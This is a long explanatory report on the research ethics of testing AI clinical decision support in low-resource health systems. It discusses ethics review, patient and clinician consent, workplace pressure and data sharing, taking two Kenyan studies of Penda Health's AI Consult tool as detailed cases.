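# Testing AI tools in low-resource health systems: ethics review, consent, staff pay and fairness

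## What an AI health pilot is and what research ethics asks of it

An AI health pilot is a limited trial of an artificial intelligence tool in real care, or with real health workers, before anyone decides whether to adopt it widely. Many pilots now take place in low-resource health systems, which do not have enough trained staff, money, equipment or medicines for their patients. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have hosted several, often with foreign funding and a foreign company's model.

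The people who run a pilot usually hope the tool will improve care and want evidence of whether it does. While they gather that evidence, patients and staff bear the risk and do the extra work. Research ethics exists to govern such situations, although its rules were developed mostly for drugs and vaccines.

### Why pilots go where clinicians are few

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a report by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues on a trial in Kenya, gives these figures. Other staff provide care that doctors would otherwise give. Kenya's clinical officers are licensed clinicians with a three-year diploma, and they see most primary care patients with no doctor present. In Nigeria, community health extension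 workers, who also have a three-year diploma, often run public clinics that have no doctor. Community health workers, who have less training, are local people who give basic care and refer patients onward, often as volunteers or for small payments.

Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, so getting more people to clinics would solve only part of the problem. This is probably the best argument for clinical decision support, which is software that advises health workers but leaves the decisions to them. The argument is weaker than it looks, because some of those patients presumably needed a drug or a surgeon that the clinic did not have.

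Older decision-support software followed fixed rules. It could bring care closer to guidelines, but staff had to enter a lot of data, and the rigid rules fitted badly with how clinics work. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read a clinician's ordinary notes and respond to them. But its training text comes largely from rich countries, so it may be wrong about which diseases are common locally or recommend a test that no nearby laboratory runs.

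Staff shortages also make an AI tool's mistakes harder to catch. A clinical officer working alone on a night shift may have nobody to ask about a doubtful suggestion. Cheryl Macpherson, a bioethicist interviewed in the Fogarty International Center's *The Ethical Use of AI Tools in Global Health Research* (2026), worries that poorer countries are more exposed to misuse of AI because they may be more eager to benefit from it.

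### Three kinds of tool

With LLM advice on notes, the clinician types the patient's symptoms, findings, diagnosis and planned treatment into an electronic record. The software sends that text to the model, which returns comments. In the Kenyan trial, a red alert meant that the model had classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. The clinician could act on the alert or ignore it. Such a tool can produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. Its comments also depend on what the clinician wrote down, so if nobody asked about a cough, the model cannot take it into account.

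AI tools that read images or heart traces do a narrower job. Developers train a model on many x-rays, eye photographs or electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for which the diagnosis is already known. The model then scores each new image or recording for a particular disease, and the team picks a cut-off above which staff refer the patient. Lowering the cut-off misses fewer sick people but sends more healthy people to hospital needlessly. Researchers can check these tools against a reference test more easily than they can check free-form advice. Somebody still has to take the picture or attach the electrodes, which takes time away from other work in a short-staffed clinic.

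In AI analysis of consultations, a phone or recorder captures the conversation, speech recognition turns it into text, and a language model drafts a note, picks out symptoms or suggests what the health worker should do next. Each step can introduce errors, particularly in languages with little training data. Henry Silverman, another of the ethicists in the Fogarty International Center piece, points out that patients "can live or die by medical records". The recording also contains the voices of the patient, the health worker and perhaps a relative in the room.

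### The seven requirements

*What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), by Emanuel, Wendler and Grady of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), sets out seven requirements for ethical research. The three ethicists thought consent, the answer most people would give to the title's question, was inadequate. They drew the requirements from the literature and from existing codes, which they observed had mostly been written in response to particular scandals and so had gaps. For example, the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, does not mention independent review. The Fogarty International Center, the NIH's arm for global health, now treats the seven requirements as the accepted framework and applies them to AI.

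| Requirement | What it means for an AI pilot |
|---|---|
| Social value | The answer could improve care where the pilot runs, and the team will share it even if the tool fails. |
| Scientific validity | The study has enough patients and a fair enough comparison to show whether the tool helps. |
| Fair selection of subjects | The team picks clinics because the question concerns their patients, and not because those patients are easy to enrol. |
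| Favourable risk and benefit | Someone can catch bad advice before it does harm, and the likely gain justifies the risk that remains. |
| Independent review | People with no stake in the tool approve the study before it starts and have the power to stop it. |
| Informed consent | Participants learn what the tool is, what its risks and alternatives are, and that they may refuse. |
| Respect for participants | The team guards their data, lets them withdraw, watches for harm and tells them what it found. |

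Independent review and informed consent are procedures, unlike the other five requirements. They guard against conflicts of interest and protect people's control over what happens to them, and Emanuel and colleagues accept that other procedures can sometimes do the same job. For example, research on unconscious emergency patients may go ahead without consent under strict conditions. The other five requirements have no substitute. Emanuel and colleagues consider a study too small to answer its question unethical even if every patient consented, because it exposes people to risk and burden for nothing.

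They also exclude payment and unrelated services from the comparison of risks and benefits. If such extras counted, a sponsor could make any risk acceptable by paying more. A clinic may badly need the laptops, internet connections or free visits that come with a pilot, but these don't offset unsafe advice.

Respect for participants is perhaps the easiest requirement to neglect, because much of what it requires comes after the data are collected. The NIH Clinical Center's *Ethics in Clinical Research*, a guide for volunteers, acknowledges that researchers are not always good about passing on results and advises volunteers to ask if they aren't told.

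For research in developing countries, the same ethicists later added an eighth requirement, collaborative partnership, under which local researchers, policy-makers and communities should determine whether a study is acceptable and responds to their health problems. AI can also make the original seven harder to meet. Rosamond Rhodes, also interviewed by the Fogarty International Center, argues that a model trained on patients in rich countries may be unreliable elsewhere, which would undermine both a study's validity and its balance of risk and benefit. Vina Vaswani doubts that anyone can explain a model's outputs well enough for consent to be fully informed. This doubt seems overstated, since patients agree to drug trials without following the pharmacology. They chiefly need to know that the tool is unproven, who checks its advice, where their data go and what care they get if they say no.

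### What Helsinki, CIOMS and WHO require

Three international texts turn these ideas into rules or advice. None is itself law, though national rules and ethics committees draw on them.

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the current version of its Declaration of Helsinki in October 2024. An ethics committee must approve a study before it begins, and international research needs approval from committees in both the sponsoring and the host country. Participants who can consent must do so freely, after learning the study's aims, methods, funding, risks and benefits. The 2024 text replaces "subjects" with "participants" and calls for engagement with communities before, during and after a study. The WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* stresses scientific rigour and careful distribution of benefits,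 risks and burdens.

The 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), require research in low-resource settings to respond to local health needs. Sponsors must help build local research capacity and make every effort to provide whatever proves useful after the study ends. Each study must be reviewed both locally and in the sponsor's country, to standards no less strict than those of the sponsor's country. This rule is meant to prevent what critics call ethics dumping, the export of research that the researchers' home country would not allow.

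The newest of the three is WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, published in July 2026. It covers the use of AI to analyse health data and carry out research, as well as research on AI tools themselves, including pilots. WHO describes its "considerations" as a starting point, and they do not bind ethics committees. Much of the report concerns weaknesses in the present system. Committees may lack expertise in AI and often see a project before its risks are clear, and private companies may never submit their work for review. WHO therefore wants funders, journals, regulators and those who control access to data to share the oversight. Its earlier guidance on large multimodal models, which include today's chatbots, covers use as well as research. WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* gives governments the primary responsibility for setting standards.

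### The health worker as research subject

Under the CIOMS guidelines, anyone whom a study's intervention targets is a research subject, which can include patients, health workers or both. Decision support targets health workers quite directly, since they read the advice and may change their decisions, and the researchers measure what happens. Discussions of consent nonetheless tend to consider only patients.

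The Kenyan trial was cluster-randomised, with each clinical officer's patients assigned as a group to have the tool or go without it. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers because they could not realistically use the tool for one patient and then set aside what they had learned from it for the next. They excluded visits handled by officers who had not consented. Expert reviewers also graded whether officers had been right to follow or reject the model's red alerts. Employers might be interested in such grades, so officers would have reason to care who sees them.

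Staff may also find it hard to refuse. CIOMS lists subordinate hospital personnel among those whose consent may not be free, because they may hope for preferential treatment if they join or fear retaliation if they don't. Researchers must describe in the study plan how they will protect them. When a patient's own doctor is running the research, CIOMS prefers that a neutral person seek consent, and this would also make sense for a nurse whose manager supports the pilot. A committee can waive workers' consent, for instance where refusals would make the results impossible to interpret, but the workers must at least know that a study is taking place.

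CIOMS does not regard patients as research subjects when a study trains staff in infection control and counts infections only in aggregate. That example is a weak basis for describing an AI pilot as an intervention on clinicians alone when the software comments on an identifiable patient's diagnosis and may change that patient's prescription.

Some pilots hire health workers to write test questions or grade a model's answers. To decide whether these workers are research participants, WHO considers whom the resulting knowledge is about, following work by Kaushik and colleagues on online data workers. Someone who only labels data is doing a researcher's job and may not need ethics review as a research subject, but someone whose own answers or behaviour the study analyses is a participant. WHO asks that data workers in general receive fair pay and a clear explanation of the task.

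### Three routes, and how the label decides consent

A project that its organisers call research goes to an ethics committee. In a full review, the whole committee weighs the design, the risks and the consent process, but one member or a small group may review a study of minimal risk. By default, participants give study-specific consent, which means that each person agrees to the particular study after hearing its purpose, risks and alternatives. Under the CIOMS guidelines, a committee may waive this consent only if the research would be impracticable without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk.

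In most pilots, the second condition is easy to argue for, but the other two are harder. Asking for consent takes time, but it is rarely impossible when the patient is already in the consulting room. On risk, defenders of a waiver can reply that the clinician still makes every decision, so the software adds little danger. The strength of this argument depends on whether a diploma-level clinician with no senior colleague will overrule a wrong answer that the software presents as certain.

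Quality improvement is the route for a provider that changes its own service and checks whether the change worked. Hospitals do this constantly, and if a clinic can introduce a new prescribing form without asking anyone, it would be odd to require each patient's signature before it counts the errors. Review is therefore often lighter, and patients may have signed only a general consent form, which is part of ordinary care and allows later research use of their records. That form covers their data but does not tell them that their current treatment may depend on a tool under test.

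"Not human subjects research" is a label from American practice. US federal rules define a human subject roughly as a living person whom researchers study through intervention or interaction, or through identifiable private information. Testing a model on invented cases involves no human subjects, and studying properly anonymised records may not either. The research rules don't require consent for studies with this label. WHO accepts that some studies of public or anonymised data can be exempt from committee review, but warns that many exempt studies still raise ethical concerns and leave a gap in oversight.

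Research differs from quality improvement in its purpose. CIOMS defines health-related research as activity designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, meaning knowledge that holds beyond the place that produced it. A clinic chain that tries an AI tool to improve its own care can say that it does not aim to produce such knowledge. That claim is hard to defend if the chain also compares patients with and without the tool and publishes the result with the model's developer. In both cases the same software gives the same advice to the same clinician, and whether anyone has to ask for the patient's consent depends only on whether the project is called research.

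## Kenya, 2025: a clinic network tests AI advice without study-specific consent

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 round-the-clock clinics in and around Nairobi, tested an AI tool on its own patients and published the results with OpenAI, which developed the tool's underlying model. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, it gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) call the project a quality improvement study, but they still submitted it to an ethics committee, which approved it and required no patient consent beyond Penda's general form.

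### How AI Consult works

A Penda clinician fills in an electronic record during the visit. Each time the clinician leaves one of its main fields, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accompanying prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarises local guidelines and gives examples of entries that should receive each colour. The model returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

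Green produces only a tick. Yellow means moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the record, which triggers another check, or leave it as it is. In one case from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnoses.

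Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed the threshold for these alerts because clinicians who see too many stop reading them.

An older version, in use from February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe replies, though one case had too little documentation to judge. But clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically on every visit.

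For clinicians in the comparison group, AI Consult ran in "shadow mode". The software sent their notes to the model and stored the replies, but did not show them to the clinicians. The researchers could then count the alerts these clinicians would have seen and compare how often each group dealt with the problems flagged.

### From 87,931 visits to the results

Penda recorded 87,931 visits during the rollout. The researchers left out visits to Penda's one clinic outside Nairobi County, visits without a clinical officer, and categories such as dental and telemedicine visits. That left 52,409 eligible visits at 15 clinics. For 40,745 of these (77.7%), the patient had agreed to the general consent form. The researchers then removed 1,166 visits in which clinicians from both groups had seen the patient, mostly at a change of shift. The remaining visits were split between the 57 clinicians with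 the tool (20,589) and the 49 without it (18,990).

Those two figures add up to 39,579, but the study's reported total is 39,849. OpenAI gives 20,859 visits for the clinicians with the tool, which would produce that total, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The error is too small to affect the findings.

To measure quality, 108 physicians chosen by OpenAI, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know that the study concerned an AI tool or which clinicians had it. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover 1 March to 18 April, after a month in which staff got used to the software.

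| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 13.9 |

The reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors barely changed when Korom and colleagues accounted for each clinician having treated many patients. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. But when raters don't know which group a visit belongs to, such disagreement is more likely to obscure a real difference than to create a false one.

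A more serious worry is that the physicians rated the visits from written notes. AI Consult pushes clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the comparison group. A fuller note can make the same care look better. This could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but it less convincingly explains the fall in wrong prescriptions, which the raters also found. When two OpenAI models rated the visits instead, they generally found larger benefits than the physicians had. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because an LLM had already assessed the notes as clinicians wrote them.

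Patients did not report a clear benefit. Penda's staff phone patients eight days after a visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the comparison group, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to quality, because those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that clinicians made better decisions, but no evidence yet that patients recovered better.

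Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven from the group with the tool and five from the comparison group. Penda's review found no case in which the model's advice had created a new risk. One patient in each group died. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in the first month. The model had recommended oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing, but red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

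The other death was of a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the comparison group. The model had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but shadow mode hid them from the clinician. Close to 40% of comparison visits, or roughly 7,000, ended with an unresolved red alert, so no one could have told from those alerts alone which patient was about to die. The committee could still reasonably have asked whether a person should watch the hidden alerts for a few emergencies, such as chest pain, even if that weakened the comparison somewhat.

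### The committee's reasons

The committee belongs to AMREF Health Africa, a health organisation, and was one of several Kenyan bodies that approved the study. According to Korom and colleagues, it reasoned that patients would receive the same care as they would have during the rollout anyway, and that the researchers would use only data that Penda collected routinely, with no patient identifiers. Penda's general consent form already covered research on such data, as well as the follow-up calls. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended. None did, but this is reassuring only if they knew there was a study.

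The points about data are sound. Penda trains clinicians not to put names or numbers in their notes, and its data team found possible identifiers in only about 5 notes per 10,000 and blacked them out. These precautions protect privacy, but a patient may care more about whether untested software is influencing the prescription. In 11,664 eligible visits, the patient had not agreed to the general form. The researchers left those records out of the analysis, but AI Consult reviewed every visit, so not agreeing to the form apparently did not keep the tool out of the consultation.

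Everything else depends on the claim that patients received the care they would have received without the study. That is true almost by definition if the comparison is with the rollout, but clinicians who treated about half the patients were working with a tool that was new since the previous December. The claim therefore depends on whether Penda would have introduced AI Consult in this way without a study.

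*Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dispute over government health programmes. Watson and colleagues argue that if a programme would go ahead without the research, an ethics committee should oversee only what the researchers add, such as data collection and analysis. Weijer and Taljaard reply that when a government randomises communities so that researchers can evaluate a programme, it is not introducing the programme as usual.

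It seems likely that Penda would have launched the tool without the study, but much less likely that it would have launched it in this form. The company had been building decision support since 2019 and had good reason to introduce a new version in stages. Drawing lots is also a fair way to decide who gets it first. But Penda paired clinicians within each clinic before assigning them, and it ran the tool invisibly for the comparison group. A manager who only wanted a cautious launch would have little need to do either. The committee's file number dates from 2024, so the research plan was apparently under way before the rollout began.

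The study's main text leaves unclear whether clinicians in the comparison group lost access to the older, click-to-use version in January. If they did, their patients lost any benefit it provided. Patients in a comparison group should not lose effective care that they would have had without the trial.

OpenAI's role is relevant to whether the project was meant only to improve the clinics' own service. Seven of the 18 authors work for the company, which also advised on the tool's further development. This doesn't show that the results are biased, and the team did publish the disappointing finding on patient outcomes. OpenAI presents the study as an early template for other health organisations. A clinic chain that wanted only to improve its own service would not need to provide a template for others, or need a panel of physicians from around the world.

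### Care improvement, research and the Ottawa Statement

Ethics committees have struggled before with the boundary between research and service improvement. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* (Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues, 2018) discusses a trial in which five specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted a surgical safety checklist in random order. The ethics committee advised that using routine, anonymised patient data was service improvement and needed neither further approval nor patients' consent.

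Some writers would accept this because they think such projects are not research in the regulatory sense, and others because they think using anonymised routine data should exempt a project from review. Faden and colleagues go further, arguing that patients and staff have a duty to contribute to learning in a health system, so low-risk studies can be part of ordinary care with only a public notice. Goldstein and colleagues reject all three positions. In their view, a project that aims at general knowledge and intervenes on people is research, and the Norwegian committee overlooked the surgeons, whose behaviour the checklist was meant to change.

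The most detailed guidance is the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012). It counts every cluster-randomised trial as research, including trials of quality improvement, because nobody randomises groups just to run a service. By this standard, Penda's study needed ethics review, which it received.

The Ottawa Statement also offers a better defence of the committee than the committee's own reasons do. It defines a research participant as someone who is the intended recipient of the intervention, whose surroundings researchers deliberately manipulate, whom they interact with to collect data, or about whom they obtain identifiable private information. A patient does not become a participant merely because their clinician is in a trial of quality improvement. The clinician must still act in the patient's interest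 and meet professional standards, so the trial should not put the patient's welfare at risk. Receiving people's data in anonymised form does not make them participants either. If Penda's patients were not research participants, the committee had no requirement for study-specific consent to waive.

There were also practical reasons not to seek study-specific consent. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, and a proper conversation about the study at each visit would have taken time from care. Patients who refused might also have differed from those who agreed, which would have distorted the results. Penda could have switched the tool on for everybody without a study or consent, but it would have learned very little. *Gathering speed and countering tensions in the rapid learning health system* argues that applying only research ethics to such projects can weaken the duty to improve care.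 Providers have a reason not to evaluate a tool carefully if doing so brings requirements they could avoid by simply launching it.

This argument is strong, but it fits a training course for clinicians better than it fits AI Consult. The Ottawa Statement does not count patients as research subjects when an intervention promotes good practice among professionals and "does not directly intervene in patient care". AI Consult comments on one patient's diagnosis while that patient is still in the clinic. In reply to the Statement, *The ethics of cluster randomized trials requires further evaluation* argues that patients whom an intervention affects indirectly may be research subjects too.

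If they are, the Ottawa Statement applies the same feasibility and minimal-risk tests for a waiver as the CIOMS guidelines. None of the reported reasons concerns feasibility. On 22 April, four days after the rollout ended, the trial by Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients at Kenyan clinics with written consent. Asking patients for consent was therefore possible, at least for a smaller study.

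The audit of the older version was encouraging but small. It found no unsafe replies among 99, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. AI Consult gave clinicians 155,450 responses during the study, so even a much lower rate could have meant hundreds of unsafe suggestions. Most would presumably have done no harm, because a clinician had to act on a suggestion before it could affect a patient. The safety reports support this, although they cover only the problems that staff noticed and chose to report.

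On balance, the committee could reasonably decide not to require a separate signature from every patient, but it had less reason to rely on the general form alone. The Ottawa Statement suggests leaflets or posters where a committee has waived consent. A notice in each waiting room would have cost little, and it could have stated that some clinicians were using an AI tool under study, that an American company was paying for the research, and that patients could keep their records out of the study.

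A Kenyan study gives some support for telling people about the company. For *Kenyan health stakeholder views on individual consent, general notification and governance processes* (2019), Mbuthia, Molyneux and colleagues interviewed 34 health managers, health workers and researchers at two public hospitals on the coast. Most saw the reuse of patient records as a public good. How much consent or notice they wanted depended on the kind of data, its use and who would use it, and they worried about fairness, particularly when the user was outside the public sector. Some feared that refusals would damage health planning. The study did not include patients, so it is not direct evidence of what Penda's patients would have wanted.

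### What clinicians could refuse

The clinicians' status is much clearer. They were research participants under both the Ottawa Statement and the CIOMS guidelines because AI Consult advised them directly, so the researchers needed their consent or a waiver. Korom and colleagues report explicit written consent from clinicians only for an anonymous survey at the end. They sought that consent because Penda does not ordinarily run such surveys. Of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 answered. All 36 said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. In the comparison group, 23 of 49 answered.

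As the employer, Penda assigned the tool and tracked each clinician's "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the record was still red. In the first month this rate was about 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to resolve them than clinicians who could not. This concerned Penda because its reviewers considered the alerts generally good.

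From March, colleagues whom Penda had chosen as champions coached clinicians every week, and branch managers explained why the tool mattered. Managers publicised good examples and recognised clinicians and clinics that used it well. Penda also sent each clinician with the tool their own left-in-red rate and showed which tenth of their peers they fell into. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

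The campaign seems to have been essential to the result. During the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6.4% and 4.3%, and neither was statistically significant. The study therefore tested the software together with management's effort to make clinicians use it. If clinicians had been free to ignore both the software and the campaign, Penda might have found little benefit.

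The left-in-red rate is also a crude way to judge clinicians, because it does not distinguish sound decisions to reject an alert from careless ones. Across both groups, the physician raters found a diagnostic error serious enough to count in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis, and a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert on the treatment. One clinician complained that the tool kept marking injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinician who wanted a better rank could change the treatment just to clear the alert.

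Penda was ranking clinicians by how rarely they left the AI's advice unresolved, which weakens the argument for leaving patients out of the consent process. That argument depends on clinicians being free to reject bad advice. The pressure may well have been good for most patients, since most clinicians had been ignoring useful warnings, but it made clinicians a less independent safeguard.

The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. A typical clinician with the tool contributed 395 visits, so the difference adds up to about 22 hours of extra work over eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues describe incentives in the form of recognition and do not mention extra pay.

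An employer does not normally need research consent to introduce software or check how staff use it. Clinicians who prefer paper cannot opt out of an electronic record, and Penda had monitored quality for years. Some ethicists would extend this reasoning to research. According to Goldstein and colleagues' review of gaps in the Ottawa Statement, van der Graaf and colleagues hold that health professionals should not be able to decline easily when a trial aims to improve patients' care, because professional codes already protect their interests. Weijer and Taljaard answer that a duty to improve care does not remove the right to refuse an experiment, and that a study can expose substandard work and damage someone's reputation.

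Weijer and Taljaard have the stronger argument where the employer helps to run the study. Clinicians may have to accept a tool as part of the job, but that doesn't oblige them to let their employer and a technology company use data on their performance in published research. Korom, the study's first author, was Penda's chief medical officer, and a clinical officer might well hesitate to refuse a project with that backing. The researchers removed clinicians' identities from the dataset they analysed, but Penda's managers needed to know who was leaving alerts unresolved to coach them. The Ottawa Statement recommends keeping such performance data within the research team, which was impossible here because the coaching was part of what the study tested.

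The reasons Korom and colleagues report for the waiver all concern patients, though Penda could also have argued that refusals by health workers would spoil the results. This omission is common. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reviewed cluster trials in which groups adopt an intervention in random order and found that statements about consent rarely dealt with health workers.

The safeguards for employees are simple. Weijer and colleagues recommend that managers stay out of the room when researchers ask for consent and never learn who refused. Goldstein and colleagues, in their paper on quality improvement, add that staff should be told explicitly that taking part will not affect their job or benefits, and that an independent person should oversee the process. At Penda, clinicians who declined could have kept using AI Consult at work while the researchers excluded their visits from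 the analysis. Penda could also have promised in writing that no clinician's left-in-red rate would affect their pay, promotion or contract.

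## Kenya, 2025: the same tool in a trial with written consent

Soon after its rollout study, Penda hosted a randomised trial of AI Consult at its 16 clinics, from 22 April to 16 July 2025. This time researchers asked both patients and clinical officers for written consent. Ambrose Agweyu, of the Kenya Medical Research Institute–Wellcome Trust Research Programme, led the trial, and PATH, an American global health non-profit, sponsored it. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026. The two studies handled consent differently for nearly the same software.

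### Who agreed to take part

Research assistants approached patients before the consultation, so clinicians did not have to explain the study. Children could join if a guardian signed, and those aged 12 to 18 also had to give their own agreement, known as assent. The trial excluded people who had come for planned visits such as vaccinations, people who lacked the mental capacity to consent, and anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral.

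| Stage of the trial | Patients |
|---|---|
| Research assistants screened | 17,626 |
| Did not meet the entry criteria | 6,713 |
| Met the criteria | 10,913 |
| Declined | 322 |
| Gave written consent | 10,591 |
| Saw an officer who had not consented | 570 |
| Saw officers from both groups | 306 |
| Had no matching clinic record | 13 |
| Remained in the two groups | 9,702 |
| Withdrew, could not be reached, or saw several officers from one group | 355 |
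| Counted in the main result | 9,347 |

The 322 people who declined were 3% of those eligible. The true share of unwilling people was probably higher, because Agweyu and colleagues counted anyone who would not accept follow-up calls as ineligible. They do not say how many of the 6,713 ineligible people were excluded for this reason. If one in twenty were, the refusal rate would be about 6%.

The trial lost more patients because their clinician hadn't consented than because they hadn't consented themselves. The 570 patients in the table had signed a form but then saw an officer who hadn't, so the researchers removed them. Participating officers saw an average of 94 trial patients each, so 570 is about the workload of six officers, though a larger number may each have seen a few trial patients during a shift change. The removals reduced the number of recruited patients by 5%, which seems a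 reasonable loss for letting officers refuse to take part.

Still, 103 officers agreed to take part, almost as many as the 106 clinicians the rollout study had included without asking. They may have agreed because they liked the tool. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied the older, click-to-use version at the same clinics and found that clinicians rated only 31% of its replies, but 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Officers may also have found it hard to refuse a project their employer supported. Agweyu and colleagues do not say who asked the officers or whether managers learned their answers. Somebody at Penda must have known who was taking part, because AI Consult was switched on or off for each officer in Penda's own record system.

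The 3% refusal rate measures something different from the 22% of eligible visits in the rollout study for which Korom and colleagues had no agreement to Penda's general consent form. The gap therefore doesn't show that patients are happier to join a study somebody has explained to them than to sign a blanket form. The 3% is a share of patients, while the 22% is a share of visits. The general form covers only records, and an agreement could be missing because the patient refused or because nobody at a busy reception desk raised it. Patients who declined the trial had to say no to a research assistant in person, which is harder than leaving a form unsigned, and the trial had already excluded those who didn't want phone calls.

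Payment could affect refusals too. Neither the trial report nor PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a public summary of the protocol, mentions paying patients or officers to take part, but some may still have been paid. A free visit or a bus fare gives a patient an extra reason to sign, so the 3% would mean less if the trial offered either. Agweyu and colleagues say they added no incentives for officers to follow guidelines, write fuller notes or use the tool.

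The low refusal rate weakens one practical objection to asking for consent, that refusals would leave researchers with an unrepresentative group. Refusals removed far fewer people from this trial than its entry criteria did. The rate is poor evidence of how well patients understood what they had signed, and the researchers don't report testing this.

### What patients learned about the AI

During the consent conversation, research assistants told patients that an electronic tool incorporating AI would assist clinicians in consultations. They did not say whether a patient's own officer had the tool. Patients could not find out by looking either, because the AI's comments were not visible to them, according to *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a statement from the University of Birmingham, one of the partner institutions.

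There was a good reason not to tell patients which group they were in. Much of the evidence came from their descriptions of symptoms by phone, and patients who knew that an AI had checked their treatment might have felt reassured or suspicious. Drug trials ordinarily withhold this information too, and doing so is compatible with informed consent as long as people know that there are two groups and that they won't learn which one they are in. The sentence that Agweyu and colleagues report does not quite meet that condition, because about half the patients were treated without AI assistance. PATH explains plainly in its summary that some clinicians would work without the tool, and patients should have heard the same explanation.

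The reason for secrecy also no longer applied after the last phone call. The researchers held a workshop on the findings for Penda's managers, health ministry leaders and other local stakeholders. But they describe no plan to tell patients which group they had been in or what the trial found, though they could have done both by text message.

Researchers elsewhere have found it difficult to decide how much more a consent form should say about AI. Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, interviewed 11 investigators who had worked on trials of AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The investigators wanted researchers to explain risks and benefits in ways that suit people with different levels of health literacy. They doubted that patients understand how widely their data may be shared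 after a trial, and some questioned whether ethics committees were ready to assess AI. They did not resolve how to warn patients of harms when nobody yet knows the risks for groups that are rare in the training data, probably including Kenyan patients.

An honest consent form can state that the risk is unknown. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives more definite advice, based on a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they agree or their disagreements are clear. The 14 panelists recommended that consent materials explain the AI's role in care decisions and state whether anyone may use patients' data beyond the trial. All worked in the United States and were considering AI that screens patients without a specialist's oversight. AI Consult leaves the decision to the officer, so explaining its role is somewhat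 less pressing, but the recommendation about data applies directly.

Agweyu and colleagues plan to place de-identified notes, the model's replies and patients' outcomes in a public repository within a year of publication. This would let other teams check the results and test newer models on real Kenyan cases. But most patients would not guess that their data would be shared this way from hearing that a tool will assist their clinician. The consent conversation should therefore have covered, in as few as two sentences, both the data sharing and the fact that a private American company's model would process the notes.

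### Better notes, but no clear change in recovery

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, died, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, and a third member decided if the two still disagreed after discussion. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

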